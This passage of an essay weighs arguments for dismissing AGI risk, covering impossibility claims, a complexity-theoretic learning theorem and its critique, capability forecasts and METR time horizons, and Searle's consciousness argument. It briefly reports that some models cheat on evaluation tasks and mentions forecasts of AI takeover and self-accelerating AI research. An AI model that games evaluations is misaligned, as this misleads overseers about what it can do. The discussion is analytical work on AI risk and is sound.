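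Rapaport treats these as the two ends of a spectrum, since an imitation can copy more or less of the original process. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating the behaviour of one thing by means of another, which could describe either end. But they demand a lot of detail. To explain or predict how mind and body are related, they write, scientists would have to understand every cell, and every part of a cell, that contributes to consciousness, and do so for individual people, not just for people in general.

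This demand would make sense if someone wanted to upload a particular person's mind to a computer. Rapaport asks whose brain an AGI would have to copy, since there is no generic human brain. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine would only have to fall within that range. He thinks most AI researchers want a program that does what intelligent people do, by whatever method works.

Landgrebe and Smith also set a high standard for success. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport suggests comparing self-driving cars with human drivers by their total number of serious accidents, while allowing that the cars may have some kinds of accident that human drivers do not. A machine can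 exist and do damage without meeting a regulator's standard, even if a regulator might reasonably want more than Rapaport's comparison before letting such cars on the road.

Rapaport also argues that any useful model must leave things out. An animal that tried to sense everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act, and people also get by on incomplete knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the results of inadequate models with a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or one that cannot understand a pun. Rapaport notes that people sometimes fail in these ways too, and that a machine with such failings "might still 'rule the world'". This matters to the argument from lack of understanding because a machine's imperfections do not make it harmless.

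Landgrebe and Smith consider training a network on examples of language instead of modelling the brain. They argue that this can't work because conversation is too varied. They write that there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material", and that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed for a network to reply appropriately to any conversation as a whole.

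This is one of the most testable claims in their book, and it looks weaker now than when they made it in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did give suitable replies, although he denied that it understood them. The 2025 second edition still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". Landgrebe and Smith could insist that mastery requires understanding as well as suitable replies. But whether a machine is an AGI depends on how well it performs, so an argument about understanding would not show that AGI is impossible.

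Rapaport wrote in 2023 that language models only seem to reason, plan and revise their beliefs, and he expected AGI to require other methods as well. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. His reply shows that they have not ruled out other methods of building AGI, but it does not show that anyone can build AGI with those methods.

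### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij and colleagues accept much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program must exist that behaves as people do. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from data, because the problem is intractable.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. For example, when *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second method, and adding 1 to *n* would double that time.

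Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real developer. Her data on human behaviour contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, existing or future, for free. She draws examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and looks for a program that behaves in a roughly human way. They call her problem AI-by-Learning.

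The table explains the symbols, with a toy example in which somebody holds out a hand.

| Symbol | Meaning | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, written as a string of zeros and ones | Somebody holds out a hand |
| *n* | The length of that string, a measure of how complex the situations are | 20 |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours | 8 behaviours |
| *B*ₛ | The set of behaviours that people may show in situation *s* | Shaking the hand or nodding |
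| *D* | The distribution from which the engineer draws pairs of situations and behaviours | How people act in various situations |
| *A* | The program that the engineer finds; *A*(*s*) is what it does in situation *s* | It nods |
| *K* | The greatest length the program may have | The available memory |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which the program must beat chance | 1/*n*² = 1/400 |
| δ(*n*) | The lowest acceptable probability that the search finds a good enough program | 1/*n* = 1/20 |

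Given *K* and a way of drawing samples from *D*, the task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that meets this condition with probability at least δ(*n*):

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

"Pr" means probability, here over situations drawn from *D*, and "∈" means "is one of". The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The left-hand side is how often the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is how often it would do so by choosing at random.

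In the toy example, two of the eight behaviours are human-like, so random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If every situation is like this one, the program needs to succeed only 25.25% of the time, and the learning method needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of twenty. Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but for large *n* each must stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*, which rules out a margin such as 1/2ⁿ.

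Van Rooij and colleagues set this low standard deliberately. They reason that if the problem is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for developers with messy data and stricter requirements.

### The reduction

Their proof uses a technique called reduction. They show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already consider intractable.

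In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives strings of *n* zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a maximum program length *k*. There is a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. More exactly, in the coin-toss case no such program is right more often than

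1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)),

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with δ(*n*) above. If *n* is 100 and δ is 0.1, the advantage over a coin toss is at most about 10⁻¹⁹. The solver must say which of the two cases is true.

Labels that can be predicted perfectly can be hard to tell from labels that can only be guessed. For example, a short program can scramble each string with a secret key and use one digit of the result as the label. The labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, although someone who has it can predict every one. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so intractability results of this kind depend on that assumption.

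Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She can use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one correct behaviour for each string, so chance is 1/2. She sets *K* equal to *k*.
2. She runs the learning method on samples and gets a program.
3. She tests the program on fresh samples and counts how often it is right.
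4. She repeats this many times and keeps the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect program exists. If it does not, she answers that the labels are unpredictable for programs of that length.

If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a δ(*n*) probability of finding a program that beats chance. If δ(*n*) is 1/20, the probability that a hundred runs all fail is below 1%. If the labels are unpredictable, no program clearly beats chance, so no run can find one. Testing on enough fresh samples makes a misleadingly lucky score unlikely. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would be a fast and usually correct solution to a problem that is supposed to have none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

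They conclude from it that any AI system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are at best "decoys". They extend this to broad capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also deny that developers could build a mind piece by piece, because making all the pieces and fitting them together in a reasonable time would itself be a fast way to make the whole.

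### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that *D* changes meaning during van Rooij and colleagues' proof. They introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a fast program could sample from, including one whose labels are scrambled with a secret key. The reduction therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, whereas developers who want to imitate people only need a method that can learn from the distribution of human behaviour.

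Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of the game, and English writers mostly put words in an order that other speakers accept. A learning method can use these regularities and still be useless on scrambled labels. According to Guerzhoy, computer scientists have known since a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant that people cannot always learn a function from examples, even when the function is easy to compute.

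He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so the same steps would show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, is intractable. But researchers trained a network to do this in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited complexity, while their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

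That reply does not apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which a program must learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can easily learn this rule from labelled pictures, however large the pictures are. If the same proof implies that this task is intractable, it cannot show that learning human behaviour is intractable.

The mistake is like concluding from the halting problem that nobody can ever tell whether a particular program will stop. Guerzhoy gives an example from logic. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if no condition mentions more than two of the values. Showing that a particular case is hard requires examining its structure. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Dr. Ingenia several advantages over real developers, but her task may be much harder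 than theirs, so the theorem does not set a minimum difficulty for the real problem.

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij stressed in a post on X that the distributions in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from them. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce. This seems right, since scrambled labels easily meet the condition.

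A better repair might start from the fact that people can carry out algorithms. For example, a person can encrypt a message by hand using a secret list of random digits. Nobody could learn to predict the result without the list, so some human behaviour is unlearnable in this sense. Guerzhoy answers that such a case is neither natural nor interesting, because whoever chose the data has hidden what the learner needs. Other people could not predict the encrypted message either, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it lacked human-level intelligence.

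Guerzhoy also thinks a correct proof would have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks that apply the same weights to every part of a picture have a bias that suits photographs. Children may be an even better example. They learn to behave in recognisably human ways from a few years of contact with other people, presumably because they are born with brains that suit the task. So at least one kind of learner can do it, though Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a bias that works as well. He does not claim to have proved that AGI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

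Even a repaired theorem would not obviously rule out AGI. A program meets the success condition by doing what people do, which is different from doing a task well. A program that finds chess moves no human player would consider gets no credit for them, even if it wins every game. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" cognition as if a single result covered both, but AGI only has to perform as well as people, which it could do without acting as they do.

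Their claims about existing systems are also hard to believe. They say these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But almost every random string of letters is a bad answer to an ordinary question, and a chatbot gives an answer that a person might give far more often than random choice would. This does not refute a theorem about what happens as *n* grows, but it does count against their description of today's systems. They answer that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That can be good advice to a researcher, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their view.

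Van Rooij and Guest wrote an article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, in a June 2026 special issue of *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. According to Radboud University, they argue that researchers cannot use AI models as a shortcut to understanding cognition, and van Rooij warns against treating AI "as if it's a cheat code". Most of the researchers in that issue reject the picture of AI as a rival that will outperform people and perhaps replace them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*. Van Rooij and Guest's warning could be sound even if the theorem has no bearing on AGI, because a program that imitates people well may still reveal little about how people think.

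### Impossible but not harmless

Fjelland, a professor emeritus at the University of Bergen, accepts Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible but finds it less comforting than they do. Their book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear* and ends with about half a page on how AI will change the world. There they see the main challenge as finding new occupations for people whose work machines take over, and they are confident that such occupations will appear. Fjelland thinks this omits a good deal, including machine-made propaganda, surveillance and the loss of fulfilling jobs.

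Fjelland worries most about how technology changes the people who use it. He calls one such change the "degeneration effect", the loss of skills that people no longer practise. In 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the antenna of its satellite navigation system moved out of position. The system kept giving positions, but they were wrong, and for about thirty hours nobody in the crew noticed that the ship was off course. An officer failed to spot an important buoy but trusted the equipment so much that he did not report this. The ship ran onto a sandbank. Fjelland fears that people who let chatbots write for them will lose skills in a similar way, because working out how to say something is part of how they come to understand it.

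He says that computers may rule the world, but tells readers not to take this literally. The Royal Majesty's navigation system had no objective of its own and was far less capable than a person. His examples show that technology can do serious harm even if AGI is impossible, but the harm comes from people's dependence on machines, not from any goals of the machines.

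## Does not knowing how to build AGI mean that it is far off?

Most people who dismiss AGI risk think that somebody may build AGI one day, but that it must be a long way off because nobody knows how to build it, and that worrying about it now is a waste of time. This version of the argument replaces "cannot" in step 3 with "cannot for a very long time". It also needs a new premise, that a task nobody knows how to do will take a long time.

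### Guesses and centuries

Brooks relied on this premise in his 2014 article for Robohub. He cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and a large share of both put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess". He then told everybody to relax, and said that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. He thought a malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

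In a reply to Brooks that MIRI reprints, Kaj Sotala found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and, in the next paragraph, was very confident that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Sotala took the study to suggest that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that people should not be too sure of either. He was right. A forecast of "centuries" is also a guess, and when nobody can predict when something will happen, people should take a wider range of dates seriously, including early ones.

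Brooks had reasons besides ignorance to expect a long wait. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo people's, and a deep understanding of humans. He thought each of these was much harder than making a winged aircraft land on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. Someone who can list many missing pieces has grounds to expect a delay. But estimating how many years the delay will last requires knowing how long each piece will take, and the study he cited suggests that experts are bad at this. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks says he is usually an outlier in surveys, predicting a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person. He admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to justify them.

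The study does give skeptics a good reason to discount new predictions that human-level AI is about 20 years away, since people who said the same in 1960 or 1980 were wrong. But those errors don't justify a confident forecast of several centuries, and experts have also overestimated how long a problem would take. In 2018 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition. A reply, Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including About AI* (2018), recalled that before AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, experts had expected to wait at least another five to ten years for a program that could beat a human champion. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this example is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

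### Flight seen from 1750 and 1850

MIRI compares AGI with heavier-than-air flight. In 1850, after a long series of failed machines and failed predictions, a scientifically literate person could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years. But nobody knew enough to declare that flight was centuries away, and the Wright brothers flew 53 years later. MIRI accepts that we may instead be in the position of someone in 1750, who would have had more than 150 years to wait.

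People did not know how to fly at either date, so nobody could have used that ignorance to judge which date was closer to success. Other evidence might have helped. By 1850 George Cayley had published the basic principles of a fixed-wing aircraft, and engineers were building lighter steam engines. An observer who followed this work would have had some reason to expect flight sooner, but not enough to name a year.

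The comparison uses a technology that eventually worked. Nuclear fusion would give a different impression. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. As of 2026 there is still no fusion power station, although physicists understand the reaction well. AGI could also take a long time.

Brooks's own comparison with flight also works against him in one way. In 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya from an aeroplane, though it could not land on a branch as a bird can. A machine can become dangerous long before it can do everything its natural counterpart does. AI may likewise be able to do serious harm before it can match people at everything.

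### What language models could not do

AI researchers have published many claims about what their machines cannot do, and some are now old enough to check. In 2014, Brooks wrote that deep learning did not help a machine know that cats and dogs are more similar to each other than to salamanders, or what would follow if something it "knew" were false. Today's chatbots can answer both kinds of question, at least in words, though Brooks may still deny that this shows they know what a cat is.

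He also said that he might start to take brain simulation seriously if somebody showed him a simulated worm that produced all of a worm's behaviours. Nobody has, but language models improved anyway, so progress on simulating worms has been a poor guide to progress in AI.

In 2022 a contributor to an online forum argued that the probability of AGI by 2043 was zero, and offered a simple test. The word "it" refers to the cat in "The dog chased the cat but it got away", and more naturally to the dog in "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". The contributor had not found any language model that could reliably identify the right animal. A reader then gave each sentence five times to GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020, and it gave the expected answer all ten times. Ten answers about two sentences are a small sample, but they were enough to show that the contributor had chosen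 a bad example.

The writer's example from logic was stronger. GPT-3 wrongly answered that "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" does not imply that the moon is made of green cheese, apparently because the conclusion is false in reality. The reader tried several ways of asking, and even the best produced the correct answer slightly less than half the time. This was a real weakness in 2022, but in July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires long proofs.

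The same writer reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had conceded that the neural networks of the time could not write long, complex Python programs, because this takes planning. Language models now write such programs routinely. The writer believed that machines would need explicit symbols and rules to plan, and could reply that these models rely on a symbolic system to catch their mistakes, since they run their code and read the error messages. Even if this is true, the combined system is no less capable.

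What machines can't do in a given year has been a poor guide to what they will be unable to do ten years later. This doesn't prove that every remaining weakness will disappear, and people who notice only the failed predictions could wrongly assume that a claim is false because a skeptic made it.

### Puzzles and time horizons

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best score by a leading model at the release was 0.50%, according to figures the foundation revised in April. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

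The second figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context, but the lower score is the like-for-like comparison. The foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and a model that can learn small games may still be unable to do most jobs. But the games were supposed to be hard for machines because they were new, and most of that difficulty disappeared within six months.

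METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Length is measured in human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a four-hour task.

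METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026. METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Among recent models, the horizon has doubled about every four months.

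These figures depend on several choices. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% cuts Mythos Preview's horizon to about four hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Some models also cheat on the tasks, which distorts their scores.

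In a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend into the future assumes that each doubling will be about as hard as the last, which has not been true even in the past.

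### Work that is hard to score

Tasks with a clear right answer are convenient for benchmarks, but much human work has no clear right answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes benchmarks badly misleading about real work. He uses records of how AI systems perform inside the companies that make them. At Google, the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length is about 16 minutes, after some adjustments by Naam. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

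A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the time horizon for real work also doubled every four months, models would close the gap in less than two years, so its size alone is not very reassuring. Naam's more important claim is that models are improving at real work more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts, and that the gap is therefore widening.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him in part. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is well short of a 16-hour horizon. But that rate was up from 23% in March, and the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly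 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgment, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

METR has also begun testing judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

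A plausible reason for this difference is that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favour whatever earned a reward, works well when a program can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. No program can check whether a research direction is good, and finding out may take years. For this sort of work, AI developers have only slow and unreliable ways to tell better results from worse ones. This difficulty gives skeptics a better argument than our limited understanding of the human brain does.

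Kirgis and colleagues found the same weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and left the rest of the work to them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with an OpenAI model gave much the same result. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, agents that do all the engineering but produce nothing an expert would accept are a long way from replacing a researcher.

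LeCun does not think language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, because text describes the physical world in little detail and predicting the next word is not a way to plan. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He argues that a machine should instead learn a model of the world and use it to predict the consequences of its actions before choosing one. If he is right, further training of today's language models will not produce AGI, however well they do on tests.

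But needing a new method would not put AGI centuries away. LeCun is working on an alternative himself, and said in 2024 that AGI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. New methods have matured at very different speeds. The method of calculating slopes used to train neural networks dates from 1970, but a network trained with it did not win the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. OpenAI's first GPT model was an obscure research project in 2018, and within seven years its successors were in use around the world. GPT's development had far more money and computing power behind it, as any new method would today.

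### Forecasts in 2026

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, the median date was 2047. As of July, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, using a different definition, put the first general AI system in October 2032.

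In a 2013 survey that MIRI quotes, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The date in the later survey is nearly the same, but that survey set a much higher standard, so the similar dates do not imply that experts have learned nothing since 2013.

In November some forecasters sharply shortened their estimates because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure. If AI speeds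 up the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The index behind the estimate also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

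In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. thezvi is more cautious, putting the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

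Informed people in 2026 give dates for AGI from 2027 to the second half of the century, and some do not expect it at all. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of AGI. The rest is real disagreement, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI that could settle it. Anyone who dismisses the risk because they think AGI is far off has to be confident that everyone who gives an early date is wrong.

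### Preparing for something that may be far off

Even if AGI is far off, that might not justify waiting to work on safety, because people need to know how to make AGI safe by the time it arrives. MIRI points out that learning AGI was 200 years away would be little consolation if safe AGI was 250 years away.

Suppose that the chance of AGI is 10% within 15 years and 40% within 30, and that researchers need 15 years to learn how to make it safe. If they start now, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before they finish. If they wait 15 years to start, the chance is 40%. In this example, AGI will probably take more than 30 years, but waiting still quadruples the chance that it arrives before researchers are ready.

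One objection is that early work may be wasted, because researchers do not yet know what an AGI will look like. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming the chance of AGI grows by two percentage points a year between year 15 and year 30.

| Plan | Year the work is finished | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, and all the work is useful | 15 | 10% |
| Start now, but half the work before year 15 is useless | 22.5 | 25% |
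| Start now, but all the work before year 15 is useless | 30 | 40% |
| Wait until year 15 | 30 | 40% |
| Wait until year 15, when better knowledge cuts the work to 5 years | 20 | 20% |

Waiting does best in the last row, but even there it is worse than starting now if early work is useful. Researchers who start now could also use the better knowledge when it comes. In this example they are never less ready than those who wait, although they may spend 15 years of effort that would have done more good elsewhere. The example also assumes that their research does not affect when AGI arrives.

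Littman compared early safety work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars, meaning that nearly all of it will be useless. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017) gives his reasons. Littman thought people would probably build AGI eventually, but that it was many breakthroughs away. He had found deep learning brittle, since results often depended on getting many settings just right. He also worried that safety researchers were making mutually consistent deductions that nobody could test against the world.

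The last of these worries was reasonable in 2017, but it has less force now that researchers can run experiments on capable systems. For the same reason, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have a stronger case when they reply that AI, unlike the car in the comparison, already exists. They also quote an answer to people who compare worrying about AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It points out that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Developing AI without considering the risks is more like planning that move without considering what people will breathe.

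One early project shows how hard it is to tell in advance what will be useful. In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, jefftk (2017) reports that Wiedenbeck, another computer scientist, thought AGI was possible and potentially a serious problem, but not one that people could usefully work on yet. He considered a new paper on training machines from human preferences good research but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because he expected the systems that led to AGI to look very different. Companies later used versions of that method to train their chatbots, systems that hardly anyone had foreseen. Wiedenbeck may still be right, since nobody knows whether chatbots lead to AGI or whether the method would keep an AGI safe.

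In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, an online discussion of Brooks's article, one commenter took a sensible middle position. They expected AGI in the far future and thought that much safety work, but not all of it, would have to wait until it was clearer which approaches were promising.

Another objection is that a tiny chance of a huge loss can seem to justify anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and if that seems too few to act on, someone can tell a story with more victims. People who reason like this will devote their lives to whichever story has the largest numbers. This is a good objection to anyone who argues for safety work by multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future lives.

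The objection does not apply to the worked example, where the chances are 10% and 40%. People insure their houses against much less likely events. But those two figures are invented, and a skeptic may put the chance of AGI within 30 years at one in a million. The objection would be serious at that level. However, one in a million is a very confident forecast, and the skeptic would need evidence for it beyond the fact that nobody knows how to build AGI.

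## Must a machine be conscious or have human motives to be dangerous?

Someone who expects AGI within ten years can still dismiss the risk by accepting step 4, the claim that only a human-like mind, with feelings or a will, would be dangerous. Searle made the best-known case for this step in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written as a warning.

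### Searle's argument

Searle argues that a machine could set out to destroy us only if it had real motives. He says that real motives require consciousness and that computers are not conscious. He concludes that we are in no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

Searle's reason for denying that computers have minds comes from the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that look like a fluent speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Philosophers still dispute this,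 and many reply that the man and the rule book together might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses the thought experiment to contrast today's AI with human thought.

*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the review, in which Searle asks why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. He answers that for many purposes it is, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes, drives cars or wins at chess is conscious. But if people fear a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", he says, the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness.

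Searle's answer addresses malice rather than danger. A car can kill a pedestrian without malice, and Searle has just agreed that an unconscious computer can drive a car. If his premises are true, no computer could murder us in the sense that people murder each other. But to rule out the danger, he also needs the premise that a machine without malice would not do things that kill people, and his answer gives no reason to believe that.

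Levine argues in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that computers won't want to defy or rule us because they won't want anything, and that they won't object if we rewrite their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. He thinks the best computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. But a table does nothing to stop someone who moves it, whereas a chess program blocks its opponent's repeated attempts to save the king. It does this without resentment, because blocking them leads to checkmate.

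### Feeling, wanting and bringing things about

Brooks's version is more about people's confusion over AI than about consciousness. In his article for Robohub, he says that people worry about AI because they fail to distinguish real recent advances from the far harder job of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks (2015) warns against this kind of phrase in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, where he borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words such as "think" and "intelligence", into which people pack many meanings.

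"Volitional" is a suitcase word too. It can mean that a system feels something, such as frustration, or that it has a desire it can be aware of and reflect on, as a person can. It can also mean only that the system behaves so as to bring about an outcome, which is all that "objective" means here. In people, these usually occur together, but not always.

| Case | Feels something | Wants something, as people do | Behaves so as to bring an outcome about |
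|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmaster playing to win | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A paralysed patient who longs to wave | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sunbather idly noticing the warmth | Yes | No | No |
| A chess engine, on Searle's view | No | No | Yes |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness, desires and beliefs without understanding language.

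Brooks gives his own example, similar to the chess engine, of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company he co-founded. He thought it might be the robot with the most volition and intention in the world. When its acoustic sensor detects dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise falls below a set level. It can also find its way around after someone rearranges the furniture. It has no concept of people, and Brooks writes that it "makes no distinction between a human and any other obstacle".

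Brooks offers this as reassurance, but the Roomba is harmless because it is small, slow and good at only one thing. If it were strong enough to push through walls, its inability to tell people from furniture would not be reassuring. In a video that The Robot Report quotes, Brooks says that no AI system has any intentionality and that they are "all very narrow tools". Their narrowness would be a good reason not to worry, but it is a limit on their capabilities that developers are working hard to remove.

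### How a chess engine wins

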